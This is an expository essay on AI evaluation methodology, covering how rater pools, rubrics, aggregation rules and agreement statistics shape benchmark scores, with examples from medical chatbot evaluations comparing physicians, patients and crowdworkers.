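# Whose Values an AI Evaluation Encodes: Collecting and Weighting the Judgements of Several Stakeholder Groups

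## How does a human rating become an evaluation score?

An AI evaluation is a test that scores or ranks how well an AI system does something. Many evaluations of language models are benchmarks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric that a research community adopts to compare methods. For arithmetic, the metric can be a comparison with an answer key. There is no key for a task like advising a worried patient, so the evaluator usually asks people to read the system's answers and rate them.

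Most academic benchmarks don't use human ratings. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 81% scored at least some answers by exact match with a correct one, 13% used human ratings at least in part, and 17% used a language model as a rater. But exact matching doesn't help much in judging whether an answer was helpful, safe or kind. For these qualities, the score depends on who the raters were, what the evaluator asked them, and how the evaluator combined their replies.

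### One answer and the people who rate it

In an invented example, a patient tells a chatbot that they have taken 50 mg of sertraline, an antidepressant, every day for eight months, feel fine, and would like to stop. The chatbot replies that feeling well is a good sign, that stopping suddenly can cause dizziness and irritability, and that the patient should keep taking the tablets until a doctor has agreed a plan for reducing the dose. The message and reply together are one item, the unit that people rate.

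*Self-reported reasons for reducing or stopping antidepressant medications in primary care* gives some support both for and against rating the reply as good. Many patients felt well enough to stop, but fewer stopped with their clinician involved, and stopping without supervision makes withdrawal effects more likely, which favours the chatbot's caution. However, 46% of the patients who had stayed on their tablets reported mild depressive symptoms or none. They may have been ready to come off the tablets, and could see the same reply as another delay.

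The evaluator made a choice by including this item. Cautious answers will score well nearly every time on a test full of overdoses and dangerous drug combinations, but they will sometimes lose points on a test with many stable patients who want to stop a drug. Evaluators often choose items without much deliberation. More than a quarter of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed took at least some of their items from data that was conveniently available.

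The rater pool is the set of people whose ratings an evaluation uses. For this item, it could consist of psychiatrists, pharmacists, people who have come off antidepressants, or crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Patients and clinicians are stakeholder groups, meaning that the members of each share a relation to the system. Patients would act on its advice, and clinicians would deal with the consequences. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) discuss the same choice in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, for a test of whether a model's outputs demean social groups. Sociolinguists are good at spotting linguistic patterns, members of the groups know what it is like to be demeaned, and crowdworkers are probably cheapest but may need more training.

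### What the raters have to answer

The simplest request is for an absolute rating, in which the rater scores one reply on a fixed scale. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a large set of medical tests for language models, used scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. In a pairwise preference, the rater chooses the better of two replies, sometimes with a tie allowed. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a weakness in each method. A rater who sees one reply at a time may miss small differences because there is nothing to compare it with, whereas a side-by-side comparison magnifies small differences, including unimportant ones of tone or style. If two replies about sertraline give identical advice but only one opens with a sentence of sympathy, that sentence may decide which one the rater prefers.

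A rubric is a written set of criteria, each a standard that a reply must meet, with instructions for scoring. In a checklist rubric, the rater only marks each criterion as met or not met, which leaves less to individual taste. Much of the judgement is instead made earlier by the person who writes the checklist, who decides whether to include "tells the patient to contact the prescriber", "treats the decision as the patient's own", or both.

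Some criteria are factual, such as whether 50 mg is a normal daily dose of sertraline, and a rater can look up the answer. Others, such as whether the reply was caring, are evaluative and can't be settled that way. Many are both. To meet the criterion "Warns about the risks of stopping suddenly", a reply must contain an accurate warning, which is a factual matter. The warning must also be strong enough without scaring people into staying on a drug they no longer need, which is an evaluative one. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built on real patients' questions, combines the two kinds of judgement in a single mark. To count as "correct", a reply must contain no factual error and must match the physician's level of urgency. A reply that reassures the patient more than the physician would have done gets at most half marks, so correctness depends partly on a judgement about how much the patient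 ought to worry.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) used three language models to sort the physician-written rubric criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, into factual, procedural and normative. By majority vote, about 70% were classified as normative. The models agreed only moderately, and individually they classified between 71% and 91% as normative, so the exact figure is unreliable. Even at the lowest count, well under half of the criteria are factual.

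People can also define the same criterion differently. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected definitions of "completeness" for medical answers. Some researchers compare the answer with a reference answer, others ask whether it addresses every part of the patient's question, and DeLucia and colleagues ask whether it leaves out anything whose absence could lead to an unsafe decision. The reply to the sertraline patient is complete by the second definition because it answers the one question the patient asked, but it may be incomplete by the third because it never mentions that the depression could return.

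### From five ratings to one label, and from the label to a score

Suppose five raters consider the criterion "the advice is appropriate for this patient", and three mark it as met and two as not met. The evaluator needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several ratings into one. The familiar rule is majority vote, which gives "met". This result becomes the gold label, the answer that counts as correct for the item from then on, and it doesn't show that two raters disagreed. If one of the three raters who chose "met" were replaced by someone who shared the minority's view, the gold label would be "not met".

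A majority vote sets the cut-off at one half. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) treats where to set the cut-off as a policy decision, which seems right. If the criterion had been "this reply could harm the patient", an evaluator might well consider two votes out of five enough. Five is also a large number of raters. In the HealthBench data that Borgohain and Mariathas studied, 94% of cases had exactly two physicians, so most disagreements were one against one and had no majority.

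Scores on different criteria also have to be combined. Bedi and colleagues averaged accuracy, completeness and clarity with equal weight, so a reply that scores 2 for accuracy and 5 for the other two gets the same average, 4, as a reply that scores 4 on all three. The choice of weights doesn't always matter, though. When DeLucia and colleagues scored HealthBench answers for completeness with the physicians' point weights and again with equal weights, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.993.

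The label can determine a model's score directly. If the model under test wrote the rated replies and 71 of 100 items are labelled "met", the model scores 71%. Reversing one of those labels lowers the score by one percentage point. But if 20 of the 71 labels were decided by votes of three to two, and a different pool of raters would have reversed all 20, the score would drop to 51% with no change in the model.

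The longer route uses a judge model, a language model that rates the outputs of other models in place of people. Human raters are slow and expensive, so evaluators give a judge model the rubric and let it rate thousands of replies, but they have to check it first. In the usual procedure, as Guerdan and colleagues describe it, several people rate a validation set, the evaluator merges their ratings into gold labels, and the judge model passes if it agrees with those labels often enough. The preferences of the people who rated the validation set can then shape scores on items they never saw.

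A judge model's measured accuracy depends on whose labels it has to match. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared its judge model with two groups of physicians on the same 82,500 decisions. On an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, the judge scored 0.844 against a group of 90 made up mostly of residents, and 0.808 against a group of 45 made up mostly of more senior attending physicians. The gap is small, but two other judge models also did better against the first group.

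The form of the question matters at this stage too. Raters who find both "yes" and "no" reasonable must normally choose one, so their doubt is missing from the gold label. When Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the judge selected by the usual check performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows several reasonable ratings per item. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), four judge models compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline. They disagreed far less when they picked the better of two replies than when they scored replies from 0 to 5, but the order of the replies shifted the results by 1.23 times the median difference that the test was meant to detect. Evaluators can balance out this effect by running every comparison in both orders.

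### Measuring how far raters agree

Evaluators usually report inter-rater agreement, that is, how far raters give the same item the same rating. Raw percentages mislead, because two people who both say "fine" most of the time will agree often by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two raters each label ten items 0 or 1. They agree on six items, so the observed disagreement is 4/10, or 0.40. Together they gave twenty ratings, fourteen 0s and six 1s. The chance that two ratings drawn at random from those twenty differ is 2 × 14 × 6 ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or about 0.095, which means that 60% agreement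 is barely better than chance here. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) follows the convention that an alpha of 0.80 or more is reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 is tentative, and anything lower is unreliable.

For scores on a scale, many researchers report the intraclass correlation (ICC) instead. Scores vary partly because some replies are better than others and partly because raters differ, and the ICC is roughly the share of the variation that comes from the replies. When it is near 1, raters' scores rise and fall together from reply to reply. Bedi and colleagues found an average ICC of 0.43 between clinicians, and 0.47 between the clinicians and a jury of three judge models. They present this as the jury agreeing with clinicians more than clinicians agree with each other. But with only 56 rated answers and a 95% interval for the jury from 0.10 to 0.69,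 the comparison is weak evidence for that claim.

Before calculating agreement, they rescaled each rater's scores around that rater's own average, which removes differences in strictness. A clinician who usually scores around 2 and another who usually scores around 4 can then appear to agree perfectly. The rescaling is sensible if strictness is only a habit of using the scale, but it deletes a difference in values if strictness reflects a considered view of how good medical advice has to be.

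ICCs can also refer to different shares of the variation, so the 0.43 can't be compared directly with the "physician ICC" of 2.4% that Borgohain and Mariathas report for HealthBench. Their figure is the share that comes from some physicians being more lenient than others overall. The low value means that physicians were about equally strict, though they still disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Low agreement means that other raters from the same pool would often have produced a different gold label for these items. It doesn't show that anyone was careless or which rater was wrong, and other evidence is needed to tell whether the cause is error or a difference in values. In *MedTutor* (2026), a study of a teaching tool for radiology, the same two radiologists reached an alpha of 0.66 on the quality of textbook summaries and 0.05 on the quality of multiple-choice questions. *MedTutor* suggests that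 the second task needed more detailed guidelines. That may be so, but the two radiologists could also have wanted different things from an exam question.

Alpha is sometimes low even when raters agree on almost everything. If two raters each judge 100 replies, both call 96 of them harmless, and they split on the other four, they agree 96% of the time, but alpha is slightly below zero because chance alone would produce about as much agreement. The same problem can arise when scores cluster at the top of a scale. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to score simulated conversations about going home from hospital on a scale from 1 to 5, and every GPT-5 model tested averaged at least 4.87 for responsiveness, clarity and clinical relevance. Two people rating conversations like these could differ by a point on a few of them and end up with a low alpha, even though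 both thought nearly all of them were good.

High agreement among similar people may reflect a shared blind spot, and raters can reach the same verdict for different reasons. DeLucia and colleagues looked at answers that both clinicians and judge models had called incomplete, and found that the reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. In one case, the clinician objected that an answer on exercise in pregnancy didn't warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model's reason was that it didn't mention conditions such as preeclampsia. Newer models have since overtaken the judges in that study, so the percentage may well be out of date. The problem would remain even with a better judge, because agreement statistics record only verdicts, not reasons.

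### Does the score measure what it claims to?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Raters can be consistent and still wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high. We can check the scale against a standard weight, but we have no equivalent standard for "appropriate advice".

Wallach and colleagues deal with this by borrowing a sequence of steps from political science. An evaluator starts from a broad concept with many meanings, narrows it to an explicit definition, builds instruments such as rating guidelines and aggregation rules, and only then takes measurements. This keeps arguments about the definition separate from arguments about the instruments, and people who know nothing about machine learning can join the arguments about the definition. Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined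 what they measured. However, nearly half of those definitions concerned something with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness", and only 53% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of validity. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) argues that such concepts have several reasonable definitions, which differ between stakeholder groups.

For the sertraline item, a psychiatrist might take "appropriate" to mean "keeps the risk of relapse low", while a patient might take it to mean "helps me stop safely if that is what I decide". An evaluator could build a careful test of either meaning, with an alpha above 0.80, but it would be a poor measure of the other. Whether the test is valid therefore depends on which meaning it is supposed to capture.

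One standard check on ratings, whoever gave them, is whether highly rated advice leads to better results for patients, but somebody still has to choose which results to count. Relapse within a year, withdrawal symptoms, and still taking an unwanted drug are all reasonable choices, and they can favour different replies. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes an account in which a concept is defined by its relations to other concepts, and a test is valid if its scores show the expected relations. Checks of this general kind are central to that account. On a rival account, validity concerns the evidence and assumptions that link a score to a particular interpretation and use. Cruder failures can be found without choosing between the psychiatrist's concept and the patient's, because a test fails on both if ratings simply rise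 with the length of the reply, whatever it says.

When an evaluator doesn't define a concept precisely, raters use their own definitions. Wallach and colleagues point to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both gave crowdworkers only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalisation counts as one.

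## Why do most evaluation datasets draw on one pool of raters?

Raters often fall back on their own definitions, so readers can't interpret a score without knowing who the raters were. Authors rarely say enough about them. Most of the evidence for this comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text and speech, where several teams have reviewed published papers to see what the authors disclosed.

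### What authors disclose about their raters

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest of these audits. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading NLP venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 phrases such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation", and ended up with 1,603 papers containing 2,667 rating tasks. A task meant one set of people following the same instructions on the same data, and could involve marking names in a text or judging what a model had written.

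A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read every paper and filled in a form with 26 categories. To check it, team members filled in the same form by hand for 72 tasks from 41 other papers, with at least two people on each paper, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time (alpha 0.61), while team members working separately had matched each other 79.2% of the time (alpha 0.59). The model was therefore about as good as a person, though both alphas fall below the conventional minimum of 0.67. Its accuracy varied widely by category, at about 97% on whether a paper gave the raters' ages but only 59% on which kind of group the raters came from.

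The table gives the share of tasks for which authors disclosed each detail.

| Detail | All years | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of recruitment | 90.4% | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Expertise | 86.5% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Rating guidelines | 34.1% | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Training | 18.7% | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Country of residence | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% |
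| Gender | 6.2% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 5.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Political orientation | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Papers usually report that the raters were crowdworkers or students, for example, but very little else about them. Even the figure for expertise is inflated, because it includes the 40% of tasks that the model judged to need no special knowledge. Papers on subjects like hate speech and political stance, where a rater's background is most likely to matter, weren't systematically better at describing their raters.

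Authors who used people to judge a model's outputs left out recruitment, pay, training and quality checks more often than authors who were building a dataset, and the gap persisted throughout the period. Their omissions are more worrying for evaluation because these ratings often support a paper's main claim about its model. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that some authors may have rated the outputs themselves without saying so. A checklist that NLP conferences introduced in 2022 doesn't seem to have helped much, since reporting was already improving before then and improved more slowly afterwards.

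These percentages measure what authors reported about their raters, not whom they recruited. A team could have balanced its raters by age without mentioning it. The true reporting rates may also be lower than the table suggests, because a keyword search of abstracts favours papers that emphasise their human ratings.

The form had an entry for pools that mix different kinds of people, and only 69 tasks (2.6%) fell under it. But the form counted a study as two tasks if experts and crowdworkers had rated separately, so this figure misses many studies with two pools and isn't direct evidence that single pools are the norm. There is firmer evidence that the usual pool has changed. Crowdworkers did 47% of the tasks in the earlier period and 25% in the later one, while the share done by other specified groups, such as students, hired experts and colleagues, rose from 32% to 53%.

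Poor reporting isn't new. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) examined papers that had trained classifiers on Twitter posts. Of the 74 papers that used new human labels, 18 (24%) didn't say who had done the labelling, only 11 (15%) described any training, and only 8 (11%) linked to the data. None of the 11 papers that used crowdworkers mentioned pay. The sample differs too much from the later audit's for a comparison to show a trend. Geiger and colleagues also considered recording the labellers' demographics, but left them out because each extra question made their own team's work harder. Many dataset builders have presumably left demographics out for the same reason.

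A narrower survey, *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025), gives more direct evidence on the pools themselves. It reviewed 103 datasets that score how good an argument is, a question on which sensible people differ. Human raters worked on 85 of them. Of these, 39 used in-house raters, 27 used crowdworkers, 5 used both, and 14 gave no source. Five of the 39 in-house datasets mixed experts with novices, so at least 10 of the 71 datasets with a known source combined different kinds of rater. But only 5 datasets had raters chosen for balance on some characteristic, such as gender or political ideology, while 22 used students or whoever was available. For 45 datasets, the builders disclosed nothing about the raters' personal characteristics.

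### One true label

The most basic reason for using a single pool is the belief that each item has one right answer. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes how researchers treat raters as "noisy sensors", instruments that all measure the same thing with some error. If that is true, and each of five raters independently finds the right label 80% of the time, their majority will be right about 94% of the time. More raters of the same kind will raise that figure, so researchers who hold this belief have no reason to pay for a second pool.

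Suppose instead that 60% of the possible raters sincerely think a reply is fine and 40% think it is harmful. Adding raters from that pool only makes the label "fine" more certain. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and the evaluator can't tell from the votes alone which case applies.

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that NLP researchers have long seen disagreement among raters as something to minimise. Perspectivism is the opposing view that datasets should keep each rater's judgement instead of reducing them all to one gold label. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) made an early case for it in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, and extended it to tasks that most people regard as objective, such as medical decisions.

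### Agreement as a mark of quality

If there is one true label, raters who agree have probably found it, and a high alpha looks like proof of good data. A dataset builder can raise alpha by writing clearer instructions or, with less thought, by recruiting people who resemble each other.

Romberg and colleagues show how much agreement can fall when a builder adds a second or third pool of raters. On 304 arguments that experts, students and crowdworkers had all rated for overall quality, alpha was 0.44 among the experts but 0.12 across all three groups. Part of the gap is to be expected, since these experts had invented the rating scheme. Still, a builder who has to report one agreement figure in a paper will look far more competent using the experts alone.

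Some dataset builders remove disagreement after collecting the ratings. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) studies how to detect poor explanations of a model's predictions. Participants scored the explanations for quality, and some explanations received a 1 from one person and a 5 from another. The researchers dropped every explanation whose scores had a standard deviation above 1.25, so that opinions in the remaining 718 were "reasonably consistent". This is a sensible way to get clean training data, but it removes the items most promising for anyone who later uses the dataset to look for differences between groups.

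Others remove the raters. In the argument-quality survey, 18 datasets selected raters for their consistency with experts, and 3 excluded raters who were inconsistent with the rest. *A Case for Moving Beyond "Gold Data" in AI Safety Evaluation* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) compares crowd and expert judgements in DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 crowd raters of varied backgrounds had each judged for safety. A safety expert had also labelled every conversation, and five more experts had checked the labels. The majority of the crowd disagreed with the experts on 119 conversations, or 34%, mostly by calling a conversation safe when the experts called it unsafe. A typical member of this crowd could therefore have failed a screening test based on the expert labels.

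Evaluators can't keep every rater, because some crowdworkers click through without reading. In DICES-350, 19 of the 123 raters were flagged for poor-quality work. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods that try to identify such raters from their ratings alone, on this dataset and on a survey of crowdworkers' opinions. One method, MACE, estimates how often each rater gives the true answer and assumes that anyone who isn't spamming always gives it, so it has no category for an honest rater with a minority opinion.

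The methods often removed people who disagreed and left the spammers in. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of the raters. When they removed more, the average ratings drifted away from those of the genuine raters. On the opinion survey, no method identified spammers more accurately than assuming there were none. Fleisig and colleagues found that the methods missed spammers because most spammers' ratings looked like everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over. A person who always clicks "safe" will agree with the majority quite often, so a filter based on agreement may well let them through. These results come from only two of the 22 datasets Fleisig and colleagues considered, because no others met their criteria, which included keeping the known spammers' answers.

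There are better ways to filter raters. *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI-generated videos obey physics, measured how far each rater departed from the others but removed nobody for disagreeing unless there was another warning sign, such as giving identical scores on every criterion or never playing the video.

### Experts, students and crowd platforms

A second pool also costs money. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimated that their hand-checked set cost €6,300 in staff time for 41 papers, or about €88 per task, and they kept it small for that reason. Clinicians and other specialists are scarce and expensive, and an evaluator who has recruited enough of them may have no money left to recruit patients.

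For a fixed number of ratings, using more raters per item also means having fewer items. In DICES-350, 123 raters each rated 350 conversations, for a total of 43,050 ratings. With three raters per conversation, the same number of ratings would have covered 14,350 conversations. Most people building a benchmark would choose to cover more conversations, and for many purposes that is the right choice.

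Dataset builders are left with the people who are easiest to reach, namely students, colleagues and the hundreds of raters a crowd platform can supply in a short time. These crowds are less diverse than they look. Munir and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, while most rating tasks require a desktop computer. They also describe workers who try to guess which answer the client wants because they fear losing their pay, so even a diverse crowd's answers would reflect the client's views. Their review is polemical and many of its figures are second-hand, so the 60% is only a rough indication. As the share of crowdwork in NLP has fallen, platforms have come to explain less of the problem, and the habit of asking students and colleagues probably explains more.

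Some teams don't want a wider pool of raters even when they could afford one. Munir and colleagues report that many AI teams resist diverse raters because they expect subjective judgements to introduce bias and make results harder to reproduce.

### Privacy and what builders release

To compare groups, an evaluator has to record which group each rater belongs to, and this can harm the raters. If the pool for the sertraline reply includes people who have come off antidepressants, a file that lists their ages, towns and ratings also reveals part of their medical history, and in a small pool somebody may recognise them. *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (Kamikubo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) discusses how people with disabilities risk discrimination in employment and healthcare if others can identify them from a dataset. The paper studied people who had contributed data such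 as voice recordings, not raters, but a rater who discloses a disability runs much the same risk.

Their review of 190 datasets also shows that carelessly recorded demographics can be of little use. One dataset's spreadsheet had a "1" in the "Race" column for every participant, and the reviewers couldn't find out what it meant.

Some dataset builders avoid the risk to raters' privacy by keeping no record of who gave which answer. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a set of documentation questions for dataset builders, includes an example where this was done on purpose. The raters gained some privacy, but they could no longer withdraw their answers because nobody knew which ones were theirs. For the same reason, nobody could compare the answers of different groups.

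Even when the builders have this information, they often don't publish it. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) distinguishes four levels of detail. For the five raters who split three to two over whether the advice to the sertraline patient was appropriate, builders at the first and most common level publish only the label "met". At the second, they publish the split. At the third, they publish each rater's answers under a code, so a reader could notice that the same two people dissent on other items too. At the fourth, they add background information, and the reader might learn that both dissenters are patients.

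Only 24 of the 103 argument-quality datasets included individual ratings. This makes the use of one pool self-perpetuating, because researchers usually can't use existing data to check whether a second group would have judged differently. They have to pay the prices above for new ratings without knowing whether they will find any difference.

### The case for one pool

There are good reasons to use a single pool, and the first is comparability. If physicians rate one model and patients rate another, a difference in scores could come from the models or from the raters. Having the same people rate both models solves this problem, but a fixed mixture of physicians and patients would solve it just as well. Comparability requires the pool to stay the same from one model to the next, but its members don't have to be alike. Whether changing the pool actually reorders the models is a separate question.

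The statistical argument for one pool is harder to answer. On a small budget, dividing the ratings among several groups may make each group's result unreliable, when a single pool would have given a usable one. Suppose an evaluator can afford 100 ratings of the sertraline reply, and half of the raters approve of it. With one pool, the standard error, a measure of how far the result would typically move by chance, is 5 percentage points. If the evaluator divides the ratings among four groups of 25, the standard error is 10 points for each group and about 14 points for the difference between two groups. A 15-point gap between patients and psychiatrists could then easily be due to chance. Averaging over many items gives steadier figures, but it shows only that one group is stricter overall, not which replies the groups disagree about.

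A simple pool is also easier to reproduce. Geiger and colleagues suggest asking whether a reader with enough money and access to the same kind of people could repeat the whole labelling process. This is fairly easy if the raters were, say, crowdworkers from one country who had passed a published test, but much harder if they were a balanced panel of patients, carers and clinicians. Reproducibility also depends on disclosure, because a single pool that a paper never describes is no easier to recruit again than a complicated one.

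A second group of raters adds nothing on factual criteria, such as the normal dose of sertraline. Munir and colleagues and other critics of the single right answer sometimes go too far by writing as if no question had one. But this argument for using one pool may apply to only a small part of an evaluation, as in HealthBench, where most criteria are normative.

One pool can be the right choice even for normative questions if the evaluator wants to apply a particular standard. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls this the prescriptive approach. The guidelines set out one belief about, say, what counts as hate speech, and the raters apply it whatever their own views. A small, well-trained pool is ideal for this, and disagreement usually means that the guidelines are unclear or that someone has misread them. In the descriptive approach, the evaluator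 wants to know what different people believe, so a narrow pool defeats the purpose. Both approaches are legitimate, but the paper argues that most NLP datasets follow neither, and so record neither a consistent standard nor an interpretable range of opinion.

The prescriptive defence shifts the question from the raters' values to those of whoever writes the guidelines, who may well be the system's developer. Readers can judge the writer's choices only if they can see the guidelines, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found usable ones for about a third of the tasks. For the rest, readers can't tell which standard the authors wanted raters to apply, or whether the authors had one in mind.

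## Do experts and lay people judge quality by different standards?

Comparing the criteria that different people write for the same task can show how much a rubric depends on its writer. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, with ten experts, ten lay users and five language models. Five of the experts were registered dietitians and five taught mathematics in schools. Five of the lay users had received nutrition advice, and the other five had received help from a tutor or teaching assistant.

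### Criteria from experts and from the people they help

Each participant worked through three requests to a chatbot in one field. The nutrition requests concerned breakfast cereal, Crohn's disease and weight loss. The mathematics requests were for a hint, feedback on a mistake and an explanation of quadratic equations. Participants first read only the request and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three models' answers and spent about fifteen minutes changing their criteria or adding new ones. The five language models went through the same two stages.

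The experts' criteria required training to write. For the cereal request, one dietitian wanted products with less than 20% of the recommended daily amount of added sugar and at least 10% of the recommended daily amounts of fibre and protein. A lay user wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. For Crohn's disease, a dietitian asked for a formula for calculating daily fluid intake from body weight, while a lay user asked for a basic explanation of the disease.

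Some kinds of criteria came from only one group. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each that required the chatbot to ask follow-up questions, while the lay users and the models wrote none. At this stage, only lay users asked for the reasoning behind nutrition advice (0.8 criteria each on average) and for a clear layout in mathematics (1.0 each). The dietitians averaged 1.2 criteria about unsafe diets before reading the answers and 2.0 afterwards, while lay users wrote none at either stage. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after a model recommended them.

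Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts concentrate on facts and long-term benefit, and lay users on usability and presentation. Their counts fit this conclusion much better before the participants had seen any answers than afterwards. At first, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable. After reading the answers, they wrote an average of 4.2 each, more than twice the lay users' 1.8. They evidently cared about clarity, but didn't think to ask for it until they had read something unclear. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any answers and come back for a second look only if there is money for it. On these counts, an evaluator who skipped the second look would lose most of what dietitians could contribute on clarity.

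Each group had only five people, so an average of 0.8 means four criteria in total, and one person could have written all four. The participants also never scored anything with their criteria, so the study can't show whether a dietitian's list and a patient's list would lead to different scores.

### Physicians and lay people with different questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three models each reply to 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians and ten lay people then rated all 90 replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written which. The physicians scored medical accuracy, completeness, potential harm, logical consistency and whether the reply conveyed the right level of urgency. The lay people scored ease of understanding, trustworthiness and actionability (whether the advice gave clear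 steps to take).

| Question | Raters | ChatGPT 5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | Physicians | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Actionability | Lay people | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding | Lay people | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Trustworthiness | Lay people | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

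Afolabi and colleagues write that the lay ratings differ little between the models. This is true of trustworthiness, but on actionability the best and worst models are 0.71 points apart, compared with 0.54 on medical accuracy. The models rank in the same order on actionability, accuracy and completeness, and in reverse order only on ease of understanding.

The physicians and lay people in this experiment answered different questions, which could account for all the differences between the rows of this table. If asked, physicians might also have found Gemini's replies the easiest to understand, and lay people might also have found ChatGPT's the most complete. To find out whether the groups judge differently, an evaluator would need to ask both groups both sets of questions.

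The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that more accurate replies can be harder to understand. ChatGPT replies that physicians scored higher for accuracy tended to get lower scores from lay people for ease of understanding (a correlation of −0.37), as did replies scored higher for completeness (−0.38). An evaluation using only the physicians' questions would not have shown this.

I wouldn't put much weight on any one of these correlations, since Afolabi and colleagues calculated 45 of them, each from 30 replies. Eight were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, when chance alone would produce about two. So the two sets of ratings are probably related, but it is hard to say which of the eight correlations reflect this. The ratings were also noisy, with an intraclass correlation of only about 0.5 for each panel's averaged scores. Such noise makes related opinions look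 less related than they are.

In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) divided the criteria in much the same way and found a far wider gap. Medical experts scored answers for accuracy, style and precision, and patients scored them for trust, comprehensibility and emotional tone. When Claude was instructed to use simple language, experts gave its answers to questions from an online consultation service 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while patients gave the same answers 4.75 for trust. The experts' scores for these answers varied little, but the panel was very small, and a different panel might have scored them higher.

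### When both groups answer the same questions

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, avoided this problem by giving 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists the same questions. They took 90 mental-health queries from a website where therapists reply publicly, and paired one therapist's answer to each query with an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Every participant rated both answers to three queries, without being told that a model had written some of the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was clear, encouraging and respectful, whether it addressed the query, and whether they liked it overall. The therapists also judged whether it was professionally acceptable.

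Both groups rated the models' answers above the therapists' on every question. The therapists did so even for professional acceptability, where a separate expert standard should have been easiest to see.

This is the best evidence here against the idea that experts and lay people have different standards, but it has several weaknesses. Only three of the 18 comparisons among therapists are statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Wang and colleagues also report whether each group preferred the models' answers but not by how much, so the therapists' preference could have been much weaker than the lay people's. The human answers came from a public message board, where therapists may not have written their best answers. The researchers had also checked every answer for harmful content beforehand, which left fewer problems for the therapists to catch.

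Both groups were also reluctant to rely on chatbots. When asked where they would go for help, 76% of the public preferred a human therapist and 9% leaned towards a chatbot. About a quarter of the therapists would recommend a chatbot for general information, and 4% would recommend one for the kind of advice given in therapy. People can like an answer and still not want to depend on the system that wrote it, perhaps because nobody is accountable for it or because it might fail them in a crisis. Ratings of single answers don't measure this reluctance, whichever group gives them.

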